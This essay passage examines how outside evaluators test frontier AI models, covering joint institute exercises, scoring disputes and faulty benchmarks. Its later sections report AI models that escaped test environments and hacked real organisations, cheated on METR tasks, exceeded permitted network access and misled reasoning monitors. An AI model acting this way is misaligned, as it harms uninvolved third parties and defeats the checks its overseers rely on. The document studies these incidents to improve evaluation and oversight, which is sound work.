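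*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover the evaluator's identity, the scope, the method, access to resources, the integrity of the process and arrangements for review. Measured against that list, the Astra card is strongest on scope and results. It does not name the four jailbreak testers, and it omits the length of the testing period for most evaluators.

Some gaps would remain even if every entry were complete. A card lists only the evaluators who took part, so readers cannot tell whether others declined, or asked for access and did not get it. An evaluation that a developer commissioned but left out of the card is missing from any count based on cards, including the 519. A category that lists no outside evaluator may have had one whose work is secret.

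A developer can change a model after an evaluator tests it. AISI found a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final configuration before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Someone counting evaluators would have found several outside checks on those safeguards but missed that AISI's check did not cover the version the public received.

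Testing a model also reveals little about the company that develops it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, so they cannot easily judge whether internal safeguards work. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

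## Joint tests and common methods among AI evaluators

On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can always solve. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Its standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer, produced the lower score. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure.

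Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR had warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which casts doubt on the two higher figures.

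In both cases, one organisation chose the methods and published the alternatives. If two organisations had each published one of these numbers, readers could easily have concluded that the organisations disagreed about the model.

Government institutes have studied this problem by testing the same models together. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and the last had two strands.

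| Exercise | Who ran the tests | What stayed the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Model and questions | Prompts, settings, software |
| Early 2025: languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language | Models, original prompts, scoring guide | Language and human raters |
| Mid-2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Models, original tasks, scoring guide | Language and human raters |
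| Mid-2025: cyberattacks | UK, EU, Australia | Models, tasks, baseline settings | One setting at a time |

### Three institutes and a maths test

The first exercise used Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose public tests it knew were probably too easy, because it wanted to study the testing process. Technical staff met weekly and wrote down each choice.

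On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the American one. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

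The corrected British score of 94.8 was still 1.6 points below the American one, with stated uncertainties of ±0.6 and ±0.5, although the network calls the corrected results aligned. Differences in the worked examples may explain some of the gap, since only the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight.

Results varied more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some of its questions cannot be answered from the text, to test whether a model will invent an answer.

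| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The scores differed because the American institute had spent more time improving its prompts, not because either institute had made an error. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the British score was closer to what a user with a simple prompt would get. The network dealt with this by reporting the whole range of scores along with the choices behind them.

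The agreement on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it looks. The institutes searched for errors because their scores differed. If all three had cut off long answers in the same way, they would have agreed on a score that was too low and would have had no reason to look for the error.

In the same period, the British and American institutes tested two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* reports (2024) describe a looser arrangement. Each institute ran its own tests on the same broad subjects, including biology, cyberattacks and software development, and they published their findings together. This gave wider coverage than a single set of tests, but when their results differed it was hard to tell why, because the tests, the elicitation and the scoring could all have contributed.

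### Ten languages and their raters

The second exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to the full report, Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. The other institutes supplied translators and native speakers, who rated the models' answers in one to three languages each.

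On average, raters found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories, especially outside English.

This design holds the model and its settings constant, but the raters change with the language, so a gap between Korean and English results could come from the model or from stricter Korean raters. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, not to the raters' subjectivity. However, most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and raters sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

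Even a perfectly translated prompt may test something different from the original, because laws and customs vary. Canada's institute rated the Cantonese answers according to the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In Canada, that copyright expired in 2016, so copying the poem there would not infringe it.

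The exercise also compared human raters with an AI model that judged the same answers. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Errors on that scale could hide a gap between results in English and another language, or create one, so the human ratings took precedence in the published results. The model's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

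Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, using the same settings in slightly different computing environments. These were the exercise's only direct checks on whether a second institute would get the same result. The report's main findings do not include how much the repeat results differed from the originals.

### Agents and broken tasks

By mid-2025 the network had moved on to testing models as agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cyberattacks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both.

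In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The stronger agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of them, depending on the language. Some differences between languages were too small to interpret. For example, the agents' combined pass rate was about 37 per cent in Hindi and 40 per cent in English, but at this sample size each figure has a margin of error of at least five percentage points.

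The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not operate the tools, and it could pass a task with a hidden malicious instruction because it did not understand the instruction. Canada's team suspected the second had happened in Farsi, where both agents did better than in English on tasks with a harmless request from the user. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. The same pass rate could therefore mean different things in the two languages.

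Even within the report, the same result appears with different values. The stronger agent's pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in the Farsi chapter and 60 per cent in the French chapter. The first figure corresponds to 89 passes out of 156. The report does not explain the difference, but if the French team left out eight tasks that raters had marked as impossible to assess, the same 89 passes would come to 60 per cent.

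For the cyberattack strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office began with identical settings. They ran two models, labelled E and F, ten times on each task in two public collections of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode. Then they changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly helped. The choice of test mattered far more. In one set of runs, Model E averaged 67.5 per cent on InterCode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Two evaluators who used different tests to measure "hacking ability" could therefore have published results 57 points apart.

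Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, affected only one of the models. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39 per cent, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because F also had two other limits on its word choice, which E lacked. The institutes had set the same temperature for both models, but it did not have the same effect on each. (The report's list of key findings says that F declined, but its detailed results show that E did.)

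Some of the puzzles were faulty. One required a file from the internet, which the test computer could not reach, and both models failed all ten of their attempts. Another gave a file's name as `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered both models' scores, especially Model F's.

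### How far the joint exercises can be trusted

A joint exercise can show how much a result depends on the evaluator's choices, and sharing code can reveal why. The work on GSM8K did both. These exercises provide much less information about how dangerous the newest models are, and their organisers say that measuring this was not the main aim. The multilingual results came from a single run per language, on models from 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) still cites that exercise in a passage on how safeguards weaken outside English. The results support that general point, but the size of the gap may be quite different in current models.

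The institutes also had easier conditions than evaluators have before a release. The first exercise took place over two months, while Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Because Llama was openly available, the institutes could examine it as often as they liked without asking Meta. They could also share logs freely, which a non-disclosure agreement may prevent.

None of the exercises gives a reliable estimate of how much institutes' results differ when they work alone. In the multilingual exercise and the fraud strand, Singapore ran almost all the tests. In the cyberattack strand, the main statistical analysis includes a term for each setting but not for the institute that ran the test. A better design would have each institute test the same model without consulting the others, publish its first result, and only then share code. The first exercise came closest to this, but it involved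 only three institutes.

### Same scoring, different prompts

The network next turned to written guidance. Members and industry representatives met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that evaluators should state their purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a common reporting template should be.

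The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Best Practice*, is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its central distinction is between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, so that scores are comparable. They should also keep prompts and settings the same if they want to compare models under identical conditions. But if they want to find out what each model can do at its best, they may adapt the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

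By this rule, both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 were legitimate, as they measured performance with two different kinds of support. METR's figures are harder to reconcile, because the difference came from the scoring. The guidance recommends ways to prevent and detect cheating but has no rule for scoring a run in which a model cheated, so two evaluators could follow it closely and one could still publish 11.3 hours and the other 270.

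An evaluator who adapts prompts by trying dozens of them on the same questions will eventually find one that happens to suit those questions. The guidance recommends dividing a test into three parts: a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompts, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This protects against flattering results but makes small tests very imprecise. On a test with 100 questions, only 20 to 30 would count towards the final score. If the model got half of them right, the margin of error would be 18 to 22 percentage points, compared with about ten for the full set.

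The guidance also advises evaluators to check that their early results broadly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This helps detect a faulty copy of a model, but it also means evaluators look hardest for mistakes when their results disagree with the developer's. If the developer's score is wrong, an evaluator who makes the same mistake will get a matching score and be wrongly reassured. Reviewing a random sample of results that agree with the developer's would reduce this bias.

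### What the guidance leaves out

The document covers mainly tests of capability that a computer can grade. It excludes:

- tests of safeguards, including red teaming;
- tests of agents;
- assessments that need specialist expertise;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of whether people do better with a model's help;
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field.

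How to build a new test and how to interpret results are also outside its scope.

These exclusions cover most of the outside work on GPT-6 Astra, apart from SecureBio's biology questions. So far, the network has agreed on methods for the tests that were already easiest to compare. It says that many of its practices apply to agents too, and its members plan to write about agents next.

Members may also want different things from a common method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, represents the United States in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests. A national institute can share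 a sound method out of self-interest, but CAISI's partners have reason to check whether a proposed standard favours American developers.

### Standards for reporting

Much of the network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for what the network calls elicitation. It also covers agents in more detail, and the network refers evaluators to it for guidance on designing the software around a model and the sealed environment in which the model works.

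Other common standards concern what evaluators tell readers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts. A report should state, among other things:

- which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent;
- the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the elicitation;
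- how many runs there were, and how uncertain the score is;
- how human and automated graders compared;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

STREAM assesses the report, not the test behind it, so a poor test can earn full marks if its report is complete. But a complete report lets readers see the test's weaknesses. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Readers who didn't know this could have compared o3's score with scores on the original version.

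Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Canada's AI safety institute recommends something similar in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department. The public would get a general description, trusted institutions would get more detail, and the developer would get whatever it needs to fix a weakness. The institute also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer.

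Shared software makes a method easier to copy exactly. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both run tests, handle errors and keep logs, and both include many public tests. The network used both in its first exercise to see how well they worked together. Anyone who uses such a tool avoids writing new code and the mistakes that come with it. But a mistake in the tool, or in its version of a popular test, would affect everyone who relied on it.

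A newer group brings together evaluators of biological risks from the EU, the UK, the US and China, which is not a member of the government network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, convene the group with technical input from SecureBio. Its terms, set out in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, restrict it to lawfully public information. It will use published tests to work out which details must match for two results to be comparable, and which can differ if evaluators report them. It will not run or certify tests, and it does not publish its membership list.

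These limits allow Chinese and American specialists to discuss a sensitive subject. They also rule out the method that resolved the GSM8K disagreement, because participants may not exchange private code or test data. If a Chinese and an American evaluator get different results, the group can list possible reasons, but it can't examine the evaluators' logs to find the right one.

Two organisations could agree on a score and still disagree about releasing the model, a problem that the technical standards mostly leave aside. In one of the group's planned exercises, participants will decide what the same finding implies for safeguards, deployment and release. If their decisions differ, the group will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or had different thresholds for action.

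| | What it makes common | What evaluators can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Scoring, record-keeping | Prompts and settings, when seeking best performance |
| STREAM | Contents of the published report | The test itself |
| Inspect and Moonshot | Software, and often the test | Choice of test, prompts, settings |
| NTI group | Vocabulary and a reporting template, both planned | Everything else; its guidance is voluntary |

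### When everyone uses the same faulty test

Faults in a common test can distort every comparison based on it. For years, developers compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had screened. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

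OpenAI had selected problems on which models did badly, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If the checks for those problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84 per cent, and a higher score would suggest that a model had guessed or memorised what the checks required.

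Everyone who used the benchmark inherited these errors. Ten reliable evaluators could have run it on the same model, reported every item on a checklist like STREAM's and got scores within a point of each other. Their agreement would have confirmed that they ran the test correctly, but it would not have exposed the faulty checks.

One advantage of the test's popularity was that OpenAI could see which problems many models kept failing and examine those. An obscure test used by a single evaluator might contain just as many errors, but nobody would have the data or the motive to look for them.

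### One common test or several

Whether evaluators should use the same test depends on the question they want to answer. Suppose each test has a bias that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, typically six points, and chance adds a typical error of two points to each run. The typical errors in the answers are then as follows.

| Question | Everyone uses one test | Each evaluator uses a different test |
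|---|---|---|
| How capable is one model, on the average of four evaluators' scores? | 6.1 points | 3.2 points |
| How far apart are two models, if a different evaluator tested each? | 2.8 points | 8.9 points |
| How far apart are two models, if four evaluators each tested both? | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

When evaluators want to know how capable a single model is, different tests are better because their biases partly cancel out. This is usually what matters for safety, since a developer needs to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level, whatever its rivals can do. When evaluators want to compare two models that each of them has tested separately, one model per evaluator, a common test is much better because its bias is the same for both models. If every evaluator tests both models, the choice makes no difference, because each evaluator compares them on its own scale.

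Going by the last row, evaluators could keep their varied methods and still allow comparisons if each tested models from several developers. Some, including Irregular and Apollo, already do. But they would need similar access to each company's models, and each developer decides separately what access to give.

The example makes common tests look better than they are in practice, because a fault rarely affects all models equally. The broken hacking puzzles seem to have lowered Model F's score more than Model E's, and a model that saw SWE-bench problems in training had an advantage over one that had not. A common test can rank models wrongly when its bias differs between them. Different tests seldom share a scale, so evaluators often can't average their scores, but they can still compare conclusions, such as whether a model can complete a certain kind of attack without help.

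On balance, the better default for dangerous capabilities is for evaluators to use different methods but report them in a common way. Common reporting lets readers trace a disagreement to its cause, as the institutes did with GSM8K, and varied methods can reveal faults that a single test would hide. A small set of questions used by all evaluators would also help. If two evaluators' results on that set agree, a difference in their other results probably comes from the tests they chose, not from mistakes in running them.

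A common set has to stay secret to remain useful, however, because developers could otherwise train their models on it, deliberately or not. The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large share of test questions from publication and suggests that impartial third parties, including the network's members, should keep them. It also warns that overly rigid standards can encourage developers to game the tests. But secrecy makes errors harder to find, because only the institutes that held the set could check it. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. The institutes would need to let outsiders inspect a sample of the secret questions from time to time, and then replace those questions.

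## What the incidents of 2026 showed about shared evaluators

Developers can share a contractor as well as a test. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular to measure how well their models could attack computer systems. Irregular has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. During its tests, models from all four developers broke into real organisations that had no part in the exercise.

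### One fault and four developers

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same kind of test. A model had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off so that evaluators could measure its full ability. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment had a live connection by mistake. Google's test also involved a fictional company and an unintended connection.

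Irregular's spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The firm later gave the same explanation for Google's incident (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each mention a fictional target that shared its name with a real organisation. None of them names the organisation, so it may have been the same one in all three cases.

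| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July; the January incident in September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, late July | By 19 September |

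On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular was not involved, but the announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a second problem on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI had announced the first.

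A direct channel between Irregular's clients could have saved most of the six days between Anthropic's first suspicion and the warning to OpenAI, but that is little compared with the months in which nobody noticed the incidents. Google's incidents were about two months old when Irregular reported them, and Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Anthropic needed only a day to find three incidents among 141,006 test runs, so the difficulty of searching does not explain these delays.

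An earlier warning would have helped more. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed models communicating without authorisation in the run-up to the Hugging Face breach. If other developers had heard about it then, they could have started searching their records about eight weeks sooner, and Anthropic might have avoided an incident in June. But the team's observation did not reach the right people inside OpenAI, so a channel between companies would probably not have carried it either.

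### Who was watching the tests

Anthropic concedes that either it or Irregular could have found the open connection by checking the environment beforehand or monitoring the runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests ended. This resembles free riding, though nobody has shown that either party relied on the other to check. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not answered.

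Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Short test periods before a release therefore leave evaluators less time to check their own equipment, in addition to making results shallower.

The UK's AISI had a similar incident in the same weeks and noticed it much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access, and in 19 cases models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the permitted network. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then took six days to tell OpenAI, longer than Irregular had taken after hearing from Anthropic. It was better at detection and slower at notification. (The activity at Irregular may also have been harder to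 spot.)

AISI's incident also raised a problem specific to shared evaluators. When an evaluator tests several developers' models at once, one model's behaviour can affect another's result. In this case, OpenAI's model used something the other developer's agent had left in public view.

### What sharing changes, and what the count leaves out

Suppose each contractor has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in its test environment. If four developers share one contractor, there is a 10 per cent chance that all four are affected. If each uses a separate contractor, the chance that at least one developer is affected rises to 34 per cent, but the chance that all four are falls to one in 10,000. Sharing a contractor therefore makes it more likely that all four are affected at once, although the average number affected is 0.4 in both cases.

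Sharing an evaluator also means that discovering a mistake once can lead to every case of it, and a single repair can fix them all. Lahav said the repair was straightforward and took less than a day. If there had been four separate contractors, a mistake at one would have given the others no reason to check their environments unless somebody published it.

Whether an incident became public depended on each client. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google told the three affected companies but saw no need to tell the public, because its model had done no damage. Google confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal found out. The absence of damage matters to the three companies, but for anyone else who relied on the same test environment, the important finding was the fault itself.

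On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said that it had already informed every affected developer by then, including Google. Client confidentiality may explain the refusal, but for six weeks outsiders could not know that the fault had affected a fourth developer. Irregular also published a long statement in August, but a critic quoted by The Record objected that it gave no dates or criteria outsiders could use to check the improvements.

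The known incidents are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because disclosure was voluntary and developers that have not searched their records may have similar incidents that nobody knows about. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total covers all the cybersecurity runs in which Anthropic believed at the time that the model could have reached the internet, not just those in Irregular's environment, so it does not give a rate for Irregular's tests. The incidents also do not show that outside contractors are less careful than developers. Anthropic found configuration faults in its own test environments too, and its models had used them, though without harming outside systems.

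### Three organisations investigate one breach

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, reported on it too. (The Irish Times article connects Irregular with this breach, but OpenAI states that the two matters are separate.)

OpenAI was best placed to examine its own decisions, and its report contained the admission about the warning in late May. Investigators with only the transcripts of the attack could not have discovered what a team had noticed weeks earlier and failed to pass on. Partly for this reason, METR wants investigations to go beyond transcripts. Its proposals include interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going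 rogue*.

The models ran on OpenAI's systems, so anyone studying their reasoning had to start from OpenAI's logs. Agreement between the investigators about the sequence of events is therefore more like a recount than a second sample of polling stations. It can help rule out mistakes in reading the logs, but it cannot show whether the logs are complete. Hugging Face may have separate evidence, and OpenAI said it was working with the company on a forensic investigation.

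A company's records can be incomplete even if it hides nothing, as happened at Anthropic. Its July search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, before METR had drawn any conclusions.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Anthropic developed both Claude and the models under review. Anthropic also tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The large search caught that incident, so it did not have exactly this weakness, but it may have others.

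A second reading of the same records can still change the conclusion. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

### What a common stop does to coverage

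Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed its internal tests, and outside tests of unreleased models resumed before its announcement on 31 August, after a pause of at most 39 days. By 4 August, Irregular had paused the affected evaluations and AISI had stopped those related to its own incident. Irregular also cut internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

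Stopping was reasonable, because more tests could have harmed more outsiders. But the order in which tests resumed affected coverage. For part of the summer, Anthropic's own staff were apparently the only people measuring the hacking ability of its unreleased models, at a time when there was particular reason to want a second opinion. A developer could not easily find a replacement evaluator, since few organisations do this work and two of them had stopped tests of their own.

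Outside testing resumed under common rules, which cover every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify this each time;
- check that the task has a solution;
- tell the model exactly which systems and actions are off limits;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model breaks the rules.

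The rules would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. They also give the developer more say in how outsiders test its models, and could make some faults harder to find. In AISI's later simulation, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped attacking outside projects when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, so an evaluator who always gave explicit instructions would have seen almost none of these attacks.

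Anthropic has added a task with no permitted solution to its own tests to see what models do. Read literally, its rules discourage outside evaluators from setting the same task. An exception for fully simulated tests would solve the problem, because they could not harm a real organisation. Lahav and AISI go further and argue that evaluators may need to give some models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, to measure their abilities properly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical work.

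### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

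On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had started working inside the company, and described three levels of outside evaluation. The table's terms come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Level | Example | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | Not named | More information | No permission needed |
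| Highest | METR | Close to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information |

The information Anthropic can remove includes customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5, when OpenAI's staff had to approve its report.

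METR was the only evaluator at the highest level, so Accenture apparently has less freedom or access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, which include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's fee and joint business are hard to reconcile with the requirement not to depend on Anthropic. METR comes closer to meeting it, but still needs Anthropic's consent to be there.

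OpenAI moved more slowly. It was still finalising contracts in October, when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In November it signed the agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks these agreements provide less than employee-level access.

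The best argument for closeness is that an evaluator inside the company might hear about an observation like the one in May before anything serious happens. This works only if employees feel free to talk. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, one of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would make an embedded evaluator less useful, even if it were unjustified.

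Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. If each of the six read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 working years to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts in Anthropic's search, so they will have to rely on samples or on filters that Anthropic built.

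METR has also become a shared evaluator. It has six researchers at Anthropic, and it also has an extendable eight-week agreement to investigate the company's four incidents. It has reported on OpenAI's breach and is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A mistaken assumption at METR could now affect what outsiders believe about both developers.

The embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, to protect Anthropic's secrets. Unless the confidentiality terms make an exception for urgent warnings, the same separation could prevent a researcher who discovers a fault at one developer from warning another that may have the same fault.

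## Accreditation of observers and AI evaluators

Anthropic decides which evaluators may work inside the company, much as Zambia's electoral commission decided who could enter its polling stations. Election observers call such permission "accreditation". The word can also mean proof of competence, as when an outside body assesses a testing laboratory. Some people use it loosely for a profession's pledge to follow rules, even if nobody has checked the organisations that sign.

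An organisation can have accreditation, skill or a commitment to shared principles without having the others. For example, a host government can refuse to accredit a skilled observer group that has endorsed the Declaration of Principles, and accredit a group with no experience and no published method.

| | Permission to enter | Proof of competence | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The host authority or the developer | An outside assessor | The organisation itself |
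| In elections | An observer's badge | No widely used scheme | Endorsing the Declaration of Principles |
| In AI evaluation | A contract for access | California's planned state designation | Following AEF-1, a standard for evaluators |
| Main effect on monitors | Limits their number, places and timing | Sets a minimum method | Encourages common practice among the willing |

All three can coordinate monitors who never speak to one another. A public register also helps, because monitors can look up who else is working in their field. But none of these is a plan for coverage, so competent, accredited observers can still all go to the same towns.

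### Badges and polling stations

Zambia's commission opened accreditation only 23 days before the 2026 vote. If all 1,986 CCMG monitors needed new badges, the commission had to process 86 a day for that one organisation. Presiding officers still refused entry to 11 monitors who had badges.

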